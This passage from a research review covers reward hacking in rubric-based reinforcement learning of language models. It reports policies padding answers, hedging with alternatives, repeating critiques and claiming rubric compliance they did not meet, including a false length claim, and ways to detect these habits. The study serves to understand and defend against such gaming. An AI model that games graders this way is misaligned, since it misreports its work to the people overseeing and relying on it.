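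As a remedy, Xia and colleagues sort the criteria into five areas, such as factual reliability and communication style, compare the sampled answers within each area, and then average the results. This gives every area covered by the rubric equal influence, however many criteria it contains. Late in training, the average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, was 72.5 with this method and 67.4 with the ordinary sum. By the last step, answers averaged 4,496 characters with this method, compared with 5,180 with the sum. Averaging the areas' raw scores instead lowered the Arena-Hard score to 64.8, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the areas with the widest spread of scores dominating the rest.

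Randomly leaving out criteria has a smaller effect. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed about half of each rubric at every training step and scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. The aim was to stop policies from relying on general criteria that recur across prompts, such as "well-organized", which a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy whatever its content. On the hard part of HealthBench, an 8-billion-parameter medical policy averaged 30.1% late in training, compared with 28.2% without dropout. The small gain is consistent with the fact that A would still average 0.4 and B 0.6 over many random selections. The reference judge in this test also used a rubric, so the gain is weak evidence about qualities that rubrics leave out.

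The strictest alternative to deducting points for an error is a veto. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels the credit for the final answer and for all the positive criteria when a response contains a confirmed error of a listed kind. The model cannot make up for such an error by adding more material, but the veto covers only errors that someone has listed in advance.

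The two explanations are therefore compatible. Without a penalty, unnecessary material doesn't lower the score, and when points are summed, the points it earns can make up for a missed decision or outweigh a small penalty. Changing only the grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and adding a penalty to the full method brought the recovery to about 60%. The evidence that summing points matters is stronger in one respect, because the grouping experiment changed the scoring but kept every criterion's wording the same. The evidence on missing penalties comes mostly from correlations and from additions to the reward that also changed its emphasis.

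### Padding as harm and as symptom

Much of the extra text in these experiments was relevant, so it was not padding in the strict sense. In the edit test, relevant but unrequested material earned three times as much reward as an unexplained name, and the policies of Mahmoud and colleagues stated more of the facts their rubrics required. A reader with time to spare might find some of this useful, but it became a problem when it displaced the main advice, introduced more errors or made the answer hard to use.

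When a question is urgent, a long answer can be harmful in itself. In one answer from the policy trained on the sum, the advice to call 911 did not appear until after 2,165 characters. Under the physicians' criterion for the feverish baby, a wordy referral is a fault because it could distract the parent from seeking care. A shorter answer with the same advice would be better, even if every sentence in the longer one were true.

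In other cases, answers are long because the reward favors breadth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* limited both policies to 2,048 tokens per answer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers from the policy trained with the full method to those from the policy trained on the sum in 83% of the medical pairs with a clear verdict. The policy trained on the sum had learned to choose different content, which the length limit did not correct.

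## Reports of single shortcuts found during training

Researchers sometimes find a shortcut while training a model for another purpose, and describe it in a few paragraphs or an appendix. Such reports show that shortcuts can arise in ordinary training, and they often explain how the grader rewarded them. They cannot show how often this happens, because researchers choose which incidents to describe and cannot report a shortcut they did not notice. Several of the shortcuts below appeared in a baseline that the researchers' own method was meant to beat, so they had a reason to look for faults in it.

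### Hedging in search queries

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a model that rewrites search queries for a large short-video platform. When someone watches a video and then searches, the model uses the video to guess what they mean. In an invented example, a person who has just watched a baking video searches for "starter", and the model rewrites this as "sourdough starter recipe". The person never sees the rewrite. The ranking system uses it alongside the original query to choose which videos to show.

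Nobody can say for certain which rewrite is right, so the reward comes from the platform's relevance model, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a query matches a video. Let $S_{\text{click}}$ be the rewrite's average score on videos that people tended to click, $S_{\text{skip}}$ its average on videos they saw and ignored, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ its average on five random videos. The reward was

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{click}}^{\,1.1}}{S_{\text{skip}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{click}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

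For each search, the policy wrote 30 rewrites, and training made the two best more likely relative to the two worst.

During a pilot, the policy began adding clauses that named several things the person might have meant. In the invented example, the rewrite might become "sourdough starter recipe, or feeding a starter, or car starter". This hedging by alternatives raised the reward because the relevance model scores queries slightly higher when they share words with a video. The clicked videos usually covered more meanings than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised $S_{\text{click}}$ and left $S_{\text{skip}}$ almost unchanged. A 5% rise in $S_{\text{click}}$ alone raises the reward by about 6%.

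A length cap hid part of the problem. The system stopped every rewrite at 30 tokens, and the relevance model scored whatever had been written by then. A policy that was still adding alternatives at the cap therefore received no penalty for failing to finish.

The reward kept improving throughout. What alerted the team was a slow weekly rise in average length and a sharp rise in the share of rewrites that reached the cap. After inspecting the rewrites, they multiplied the reward by two more factors:

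$$r' = r \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\, 1\right)^{0.05} \cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

Here $L$ is the length in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the cap cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. A rewrite that is cut off loses only about 3% of its reward, and one that finishes just under the cap loses less than 1%. But the penalty can still determine which of several similar rewrites training reinforces.

To test the penalty, Wen and colleagues trained two policies on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty reduced the average rewrite from 27.6 tokens to 22.9 and the share of rewrites cut off by the cap from 82% to 38%. $S_{\text{click}}$ rose from 0.374 to 0.394, which fits the explanation poorly. If hedging were an effective way to raise $S_{\text{click}}$, discouraging it should have lowered the score. Perhaps the hedges helped only a little and left less room for better wording.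 Wen and colleagues give no examples of hedged rewrites and do not count them, so the growth in length is better documented than the hedging.

The team now retrains the model every week and deploys a new version only if three reward measures improve and four other measures, including length and the cut-off share, stay within set limits. Over five months, the team held back 4 of 20 versions under these rules. Three of the four would have passed on the reward measures alone.

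### Hedging in image captions

A model that describes images can hedge to avoid being wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) presents a reward for long captions. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the policy's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. The reward depends on the number and severity of the errors. If an awning is red, "a green awning" is an error, but a lenient judge might accept "a red or green awning".

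The researchers instructed the judge to count hedging as an error when the image is clear. They also multiplied the reward $R$ by a penalty:

$$R' = R \cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of hedging phrases, such as "possibly" or "A or B", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance of one phrase per 90 words. A 180-word caption with five hedging phrases is three over its allowance of two, so its reward is multiplied by $e^{-0.3}$, or about 0.74. A reward of 0.80 would fall to 0.59.

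A program counts phrases from a fixed list, such as "about", "appears" and "hard to tell", without looking at the image. An honest remark about a blurred sign therefore counts toward the limit just as an evasion does. The judge's instruction, by contrast, permits doubt when the image is unclear.

Most of the paper treats hedging as something a policy might do, but one comparison measured it. The trained policy's captions had 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words without the penalty and roughly half as many with it (0.89, just inside the allowance of 1.11). The paper does not report the rate before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether training taught the policy to hedge or the penalty suppressed a habit it already had.

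Halving the hedges changed little else. On 160 images with human-written captions, false claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set, the policy's captions had 0.52 more errors than the reference captions before the change and 0.68 more after it, which could mean some hedges had been hiding errors. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences.

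### Answers that vouch for themselves

In one experiment, compliance claims came to dominate a policy's answers. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on science questions from RubricHub, whose science rubrics contain only criteria that add points. The training judge, Qwen3-32B, returned verdicts without explanations.

The researchers trained the policy in one of two ways before reinforcement learning. In the first, it learned to imitate complete answers from a larger teacher model that had access to the rubric. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers without access to the rubric and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Reinforcement learning used the same judge in both cases.

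After 600 steps, the researchers searched 4,096 answers from the imitation-trained policy for phrases that mentioned the rubric or vouched for the answer's correctness, structure or length. The search flagged 3,082 of them (75.2%), compared with 1.7% for the policy prepared by distillation.

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The imitation-trained policy's answer included claims that the derivation was there, that "the answer is at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to the other policy's answer, which contained formulas. The length claim was almost certainly false, because the judge's entire input was limited to 8,192 tokens, and 7,000 English words usually take more than 9,000.

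Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The average over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so flagged answers lost about 0.57 on average. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions. A further check, which removed credit for missing or empty quotations, lowered the average by only 0.02. The judge could evidently distinguish claims from derivations when instructed to do so.

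The other policy's score fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. This is little evidence of whether the stricter grading is fair to honest answers, because the researchers regraded only flagged answers, which made up 1.7% of that policy's output. The size of the problem may also vary with the checkpoint or the judge. In the paper's main results, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under similar instructions, and the two routes scored 0.815 and 0.829 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

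Once the claims had spread, training could do little to remove them. At step 600, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so in those groups a real derivation could no longer score higher than a claimed one.

The behaviour probably began with the teacher. Its instructions were to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that its answers may have contained claims of compliance as well as real content. The policy would have learned both by imitating the teacher, and reinforcement learning would have favoured the claims because they are easier to write than real content. The paper does not count such claims in the teacher's answers.

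A second run offers some support. When the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer and dropped the instruction to maximise the score, the policy learned a different shortcut, writing outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the effects on performance but did neither, and the judge still awarded all 30 points. By step 896, 42.6% of answers contained at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide", and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some of the answers with these bullet points may have been legitimate step-by-step advice.

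Such outlines are close to name-dropping. The teacher's wording seems to have influenced which shortcut the policy learned, but in both runs the judge accepted a description of an answer in place of the answer. Distillation kept the policy from adopting these phrasings but did not correct that weakness in the judge.

### Too many critiques, then the same one again

Models that grade answers can learn to pad too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models as graders that compare two answers, write a critique and name the better one. Rewarding a grader only for the right choice let it succeed by guessing. In the models the researchers examined, often a fifth or more of the correct choices came with a flawed critique, so they added a reward for critiques that resembled a person's.

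The first measure of resemblance was recall, the share of the person's points that also appeared in the model's critique. Recall does not penalize extra points, just as a rubric that only awards points does not penalize extra material. The policy began to write far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

The researchers switched to F1, which combines recall with precision. Precision here is the share of the model's points that match the person's. Suppose the person made two points. A critique that makes two points and matches one has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.5. One that makes ten points and matches both has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33.

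Recall had looked like the best measure before training. The researchers had labelled 49 existing critiques as sound or flawed. Recall against all of the person's points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, matched those labels on 46 critiques, while F1 on the same points matched them on 42. The critiques came from models that had never trained against recall, so few of them would have exploited it.

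Even with F1, the policy repeated identical critiques late in longer runs, and its outputs became extremely long. The reward for its critiques rose while it chose the better answer less often. One possible reason is that the model computing the similarity counted every copy as a separate match. A critique with one sound point and one unsound point has a precision of 0.5, but if the sound point appears three times and each copy counts, precision rises to 0.75.

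In response, Wang, Wang and colleagues told the model computing the similarity to check for repeated arguments first. They describe both incidents but give no counts, and they do not test the final instruction separately.

### Repetition in stories

Repetition also appeared in a study of creative writing, where its cause is less clear. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories that a judge scored against one fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, while the trained model's win rate against the untrained model fluctuated and then levelled off. The trained models repeated sequences of words more often, and a few of their stories contained stray non-English text.

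The researchers link this to reduced variety in the policy's word choice. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same ones. Entropy fell to 73% of its original value after training on the fixed rubric, but only to 93% with their own method, in which the judge compares stories in pairs and the rubric gains a new criterion every 100 steps.

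The repetition in the stories is a weaker example of a learned shortcut than the repeated critiques, because the report doesn't show that a repetitive story scored higher than the same story without the repetition. A policy that keeps choosing the same words will repeat itself whether or not the judge rewards repetition. The stories still beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons on one benchmark, so they had not become worse overall, though the new method's stories won 73.9%.

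Another test gives better evidence that the policies exploited the criteria. Policies trained for 200 steps on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development, improved steadily on that criterion, but on average the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

### Saying less when only false claims cost points

A grader can also teach a policy to leave things out. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions at length. In some versions, an answer received a reward of 1 if every sentence was supported and 0 otherwise. Under such a reward, each added sentence is another chance to lose the reward, while leaving something out is not penalized. If every sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer of 10 sentences earns the reward about 60%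 of the time and an answer of 20 sentences about 36%.

In early runs with one of the models, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. The researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, but answers still shrank, though less. The table compares this reward with one for covering a checklist of question-specific points, and with a mixture of the two.

| Model and training reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual claims per answer |
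|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Mixture | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Mixture | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

The reward was meant to cause some of the loss in coverage, because a model should drop claims it cannot support. But much of the apparent gain in accuracy could come from shorter answers alone. If each claim is equally likely to be supported, the DeepSeek model's starting rate implies that each claim has about a 92% chance of being supported. Cutting an answer from 19.4 claims to 8.6 would then raise the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to about 50%, close to the observed 51.2%. The same calculation for Qwen3-4B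 gives 32%, which would account for a little over half of its gain. These are rough estimates, since the figures are averages over four quite different benchmarks.

The mixture gives a weight of 0.5 to support, 0.4 to coverage and 0.1 to whether a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Ignoring the judge's preference, a fully supported answer scores 0.58 if it covers 20% of the checklist and 0.86 if it covers 90%, whereas rewarding support alone gives both answers 1. An answer that covers 90% but has one unsupported sentence scores 0.36 instead of 0. With this mixture, both models improved on their starting points in support and coverage together.

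Models can learn to leave out details even when the grader's instructions mention coverage. In the baselines in *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. Its instructions were to consider whether the caption covered the important content, but also to penalise false claims more than omissions and to penalise hedging where the image was clear. Leaving out a detail was therefore safer than getting it wrong or expressing doubt about it. The policies' captions became much shorter, with fewer false claims but more missing facts.

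The effect was stronger when the judge had no reference caption. On a public test of how well captions convey the number of objects, the score fell from 44.1 before reinforcement learning to 37.0 after training with a reference and 31.1 after training without one. A judge given only the image and the caption may miss omissions. On the same captions from one policy, the judge found 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had a human caption for comparison and 0.44 when it did not.

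The researchers' own reward counts errors separately, so they could vary the penalty for each kind. The judge rates false claims as the most severe errors, omissions as less severe and style faults as minor. When all three were penalized equally, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. When the penalty for a false claim was a third larger than for an omission, false claims fell to 1.32, but missing facts rose to 0.92.

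## Observation of released models

The training studies above mostly used small open models, and the researchers knew what the reward was. Companies disclose little about how they train the models the public uses, so outsiders can usually study only the answers. Their measurements can show that a habit exists and what tends to accompany it, but not that a grader's scores caused it.

### Wordy answers to requests for a phrase

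*Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025) tested whether models write needless text even when the prompt forbids it, a behaviour the researchers called verbosity compensation. Their prompt asked for a single phrase if possible, with no repetition of the question and no explanation. They counted an answer as verbose if it contained redundant tokens compared with a short reference answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' on 93 of 100 samples.

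*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* tested 14 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. It appeared as a preprint in November 2024, so even the newest models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Every model gave verbose answers on all five datasets. The average rate was 13.6% for Llama 3 70B, 29.4% for GPT-4o, 46.1% for Claude 3 Haiku and about 50% for the two Mistral models. The paper's introduction gives GPT-4 a rate of 50.4%, but this is GPT-4o's rate on one dataset. The published average for Mistral 7B, 74.2%, must be a mistake, because it is higher than the model's rate on any single dataset. Correcting it lowers the average for the seven open models from 39.8% to between 36% and 37%, which is still above the 29.0% for the seven closed ones.

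The researchers read verbose answers from six combinations of model and dataset to see what the extra text consisted of, and sorted the answers into five types. Four appear below, and the fifth is needless formatting, such as quotation marks around the answer.

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
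| Enumeration | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player has run the fastest 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |

Ambiguous answers hedge by making a vague claim, and enumerated answers hedge by listing alternatives. The other types are closer to padding. The mix varied a good deal by model and dataset. On one dataset, 67.9% of the answers examined from Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated the question, while on another, 47.6% enumerated possibilities. On the second dataset, Llama 3 70B most often added detail (32.9%). These shares cover only answers that were not fully correct. A list that happened to include the whole reference answer would have counted as correct, so the sample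 leaves out the cases where hedging by alternatives worked.

### Wrong answers and uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues scored answers by recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that also appear in the model's answer. Extra words can raise recall but never lower it, yet verbose answers still scored worse on average.

| Dataset | What the model had to work from | Recall, concise answers | Recall, verbose answers |
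|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | A research paper | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| LongBench | Long texts, with facts to combine | 48.3% | 42.1% |
| NarrativeQA | A whole book or film script | 33.4% | 29.0% |
| NaturalQuestions | 30 documents, with the answer in the middle | 55.2% | 47.5% |
| MMLU | An exam question, with the options as hints | 63.6% | 52.7% |

The widest gap in recall between concise and verbose answers was for Llama 3 70B on Qasper, at 52.9% for concise answers and 28.7% for verbose ones. Verbose answers did better than concise ones in 9 of 69 combinations of model and dataset. The extra text rarely contained the answer. When the researchers cut Llama 3 8B's verbose answers on Qasper to their first four tokens, recall fell only from 44.9% to 43.1%.

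A hard question could cause both the extra words and the error. Another experiment in the study provides a rough check on this. The researchers passed a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one answered verbosely, so the final answer was verbose only if both models' answers were. This happened on about 13% of questions across three pairs of models and five datasets, compared with the 10% or so expected from the models' separate rates if their verbose answers were unrelated. Some questions seem to draw verbose answers from any model, but models mostly differ in which questions they answer verbosely. Difficulty could still be a cause, since a question can be hard for one model and easy for another.

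The researchers also measured uncertainty in four of the models. For the three open models, they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words it writes. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured how much sampled answers to the same question differed. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four models, most sharply at around three tokens.

The probabilities for the first token suggest why. One Qasper question is about the average length of the sentences in a dataset, which is 15.5 words. Llama 3 8B gave "Average" a probability of 48% as the first token, an opening quotation mark 29%, and "15" only 18%. It began with "Average" and then had to complete the phrase, so it wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". When asked how many people had rated their satisfaction with a system, it gave the correct opening digits a probability of 98% and wrote the number straight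 away.

This can happen without a grader. If a model spreads its probability over several possible answers, a word from the question may be more likely than any one of them. However, all 14 models had also been through later training, which could have strengthened or weakened the tendency, and the study did not compare them with versions trained only to predict text.

### Shorter answers that side with the user

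Length also correlates with features unrelated to uncertainty. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 open-ended answers from eight models made by five developers. The models were responding to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study kept only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. An LLM judge marked 38.7% of the answers as endorsing the poster.

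The researchers then fitted a regression:

$$\text{length} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \gamma_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{post}} + \epsilon$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the answer endorses the author and 0 otherwise. The terms $\gamma$ and $u$ adjust for some models writing more than others and some posts needing longer answers, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining variation. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was −124.5 characters (95% confidence interval −140.0 to −108.9), so endorsing answers were about 20 words shorter than other answers after these adjustments. Without the adjustments, endorsing answers were shorter on average for six of the eight models.

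The researchers also collected each model's verdict from a separate prompt, which asked only whether the author was at fault. Those verdicts were not reliably linked to the length of the open-ended answers (−15.0 characters, interval −30.3 to 0.3), and they agreed with the judge's labels only 72.1% of the time. Length therefore seems to be linked more to how the model wrote the answer than to the verdict it would give if forced to choose. One plausible reason is that disagreeing takes more explanation than agreeing.

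If the same link holds among answers sampled from one policy, a length penalty in the reward will unintentionally tend to favour answers that side with the user. In Lamparth and colleagues' own length-penalty experiment, the policies did not become significantly more likely to change an answer when the user pushed back, but that is a different kind of agreement. The direction of the link may also vary. Beigi and colleagues (2026), whom the paper cites, found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers also flattered more, and one trained to exploit a bias toward flattery also gave longer answers.

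### Crowd rankings

On public ranking sites such as Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Li and colleagues in which controlling for answer length substantially changed the models' ranking. Length-adjusted win rates use a similar principle.

In a study by Findeis and colleagues (2025), a language model that applied a preference for the longer answer matched 57.1% of Chatbot Arena votes. That is a small advantage in a single comparison, but a ranking adds up many votes. On the Elo scale used in chess, winning 57.1% of games puts a player about 50 points above the opposition. A model could gain that much by always writing the longer answer only if voters were choosing answers for their length, and they may have preferred the content of longer answers instead. A length control cannot separate these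 two causes, so it may also remove credit that a model has earned.

### Length adjustment on HealthBench

OpenAI has begun to adjust its published HealthBench scores for answer length. It says that unnecessarily long answers can be less useful to patients and clinicians, and that length can raise scores without making a model safer or more usable. To set the size of the deduction, the company ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and estimated how scores rose with length.

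| Model | Average length (characters) | HealthBench score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

When scores are adjusted for answer length, GPT-5.1 drops from first to last and the other models keep their order. On HealthBench Professional, every model loses between 3.8 and 8.4 points and the ranking doesn't change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the company's faster models, rose from 47.9 to 49.6 after the adjustment because its answers were short, averaging 1,724 characters. That put it level with GPT-5.1 Instant, which had led it by 2.9 points.

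The deduction is 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard but 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on. Longer answers may gain little on HealthBench Consensus because those criteria test for sound decisions instead of coverage. However, the models already score around 95 on that version, which leaves little room for length to help.

Adjusting for length can change comparisons between developers even more. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives a medical model an adjusted score of 25.3 on HealthBench Hard, against 41.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B's answers averaged roughly 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would have been slightly ahead, with about 42 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 39.

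A result can also depend on how many points are deducted for length. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes a version of the open model Apertus-70B with extra medical training. The training raised the model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points and lengthened its answers by 1,810 characters. The developers deducted 1.47 points per 500 characters, OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional, which left a gain of 4.6 points. OpenAI's rate for the full HealthBench, 2.99 points, would turn that gain into a loss of about one point. Neither rate is clearly right here, because OpenAI estimated both from its own models and *MeditronFO* used a different grader.

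Rewarding brevity also has a weakness, because under the formula in the KMed-31B report, a few words that met no criteria would still score almost 16 points on HealthBench Hard. Zhao and colleagues partly guard against this in their clinical benchmark. They give zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, and the length adjustment cannot raise that score. They also base the neutral length on the models' default answers, which gave 1,151 characters for the simpler scenarios instead of OpenAI's 2,000.

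Character counts can miss changes in the number of claims in an answer. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote answers of almost equal length on HealthBench. On a different set of conversations, in which users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 tending to make more claims per answer.

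### Other possible causes

Typical answer length fell from 4,222 characters in GPT-5.1 to 2,275 in GPT-5.4, so it can change quickly between releases. The drop is not enough to determine whether OpenAI changed its graders, its training examples or the models' instructions, any of which could produce the habits seen in released models.

Instructions alone can have a large effect on a model's answers. The developers of *MDIA* cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters by adding length guidance to its prompts. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) reports that suitable prompts reduced energy use by 25% to 60% by shortening answers without lowering their quality. A chat product's hidden instructions could also tell the model to add detail or a disclaimer. Such instructions are a less likely cause of the verbose answers in Zhang and colleagues' study, which ran open models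 directly and reached the closed ones through the companies' programming interfaces.

Some habits may come from the text a model learned to imitate. Zhou and colleagues found that models expressed more doubt before reinforcement learning from human feedback than after it, which suggests that doubt words can be left over from earlier training. Imitation can also change length and agreement together. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, trained models on warmer conversations without preference scores. Answers shrank from 877 characters to 734, and the models affirmed users' false beliefs about 40% more often.

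Developers may also want some of what looks like hedging. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists explaining uncertainty among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant. Counting words that express doubt would not distinguish such explanations from evasion.

Users may really want longer answers. Votes on Chatbot Arena slightly favour the longer answer, yet in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the longer of two rewrites of the same answer only about a third of the time. The questions and raters differed, but the contrast is consistent with people valuing the extra content of a longer answer rather than its length. A model trained on such votes could therefore become wordier partly by giving people content they want.

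## How the habits are detected

### Counting words and characters

The easiest way to look for a habit is to have a program count words that express doubt, repeated phrases or characters in a model's answers. Researchers can compare these counts across checkpoints, the copies of the model they save during training. This needs no grader, but it shows only whether a feature is becoming more common.

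A check on answer length alone would have flagged both medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, although the policy's HealthBench score clearly declined in only one. Answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, and 2.8 times as long under the strong one, gpt-oss-120b. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it rose until step 350 and then roughly held.

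A count is more useful with a standard for comparison. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote the shortest adequate answer to each of 304 prompts, such as a question about the capital of Australia. They counted how many characters a model's answer had beyond that minimum. The median excess varied about tenfold across 76 models.

The method works only for prompts where people agree that a short answer is enough, and Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. This requirement would exclude most medical questions. The measure also counts extra characters regardless of their content, so a useful warning counts as much as a greeting of the same length, and a one-word wrong answer has no excess.

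Lists of doubt words have a similar weakness, because "almost certainly" and "might" express very different amounts of doubt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several language models to estimate a range of perceived confidence for each expression in its lexicon. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cautions that people differ widely in how much doubt they read into the same phrase. Even a perfect lexicon would measure only how doubtful an answer sounds. *ClaimDiff-RL*'s hedge count allows some doubt without penalty, but it doesn't check whether the doubt is justified.

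A tester can separate an honest caveat from a learned one only by comparing the wording with how sure the model is. For training, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence in a claim from repeated answers to the same prompt, then chooses a phrase to match. A detector could use the same estimate to check phrases the model has already written. If a model gives the same answer 19 times out of 20 but always adds "possibly", the caveat probably doesn't reflect its uncertainty. This check would fail when a model is consistently wrong, and it can't be applied to a stock disclaimer, which makes no claim about the subject.

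### Grading the same answers again

A second judge can check whether an answer deserved its points. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts. The training judge and a panel of three reference judges then graded the answers against the same rubrics.

The difference between the two scores includes mistakes that the training judge was already making before training began. To see what the policy was learning, the researchers looked only at criteria that had just started to earn credit:

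$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\, N^{(t)} J^{(t)}}{\sum w\, N^{(t)}}$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training judge gives credit at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject that credit. If four criteria of equal weight newly earn credit and all three reference judges reject the credit for one of them, the rate is 25%.

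| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel considered most of the newly earned credit undeserved. On the medical prompts, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the original 7-billion-parameter model, with the undeserved share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. Larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but they did not exploit the weak judge any less.

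These rates are probably conservative, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three reference judges reject it. However, the rate can rise simply because real progress slows, even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any faster. Suppose the policy gains 60 deserved points and 40 undeserved ones between two early checkpoints, then 20 deserved and 40 undeserved ones between two later checkpoints. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the number of undeserved points gained stays the same. The panel's scores suggest that slowing progress partly explains the rise. In medicine, they rose from 24.6% to 37.9% in the first 250 steps and then stayed close to that level. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that training produced more of the same errors, so exploitation probably grew as well.

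The measure also misses any habit that satisfies the rubric as written, such as a stock disclaimer where a criterion asks for advice to consult a doctor. Under the grading instructions for every judge, including the panel, an answer need not contain all the examples that a criterion lists after "such as" or "including". An answer that names one example and does nothing with it could therefore earn credit from all four judges, and the measure would miss it.

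### The mistakes behind undeserved credit

The panel rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria across the four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error by the training judge, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into six kinds. The examples in the table are invented and use the chickenpox question.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32.9% | Advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol | Advises against ibuprofen |
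| Topic match | 21.1% | States that studies link ibuprofen in chickenpox to serious skin infections | Research has examined ibuprofen, chickenpox and skin health |
| The judge infers an unstated claim | 17.9% | Says not to give aspirin | Be careful with other painkillers |
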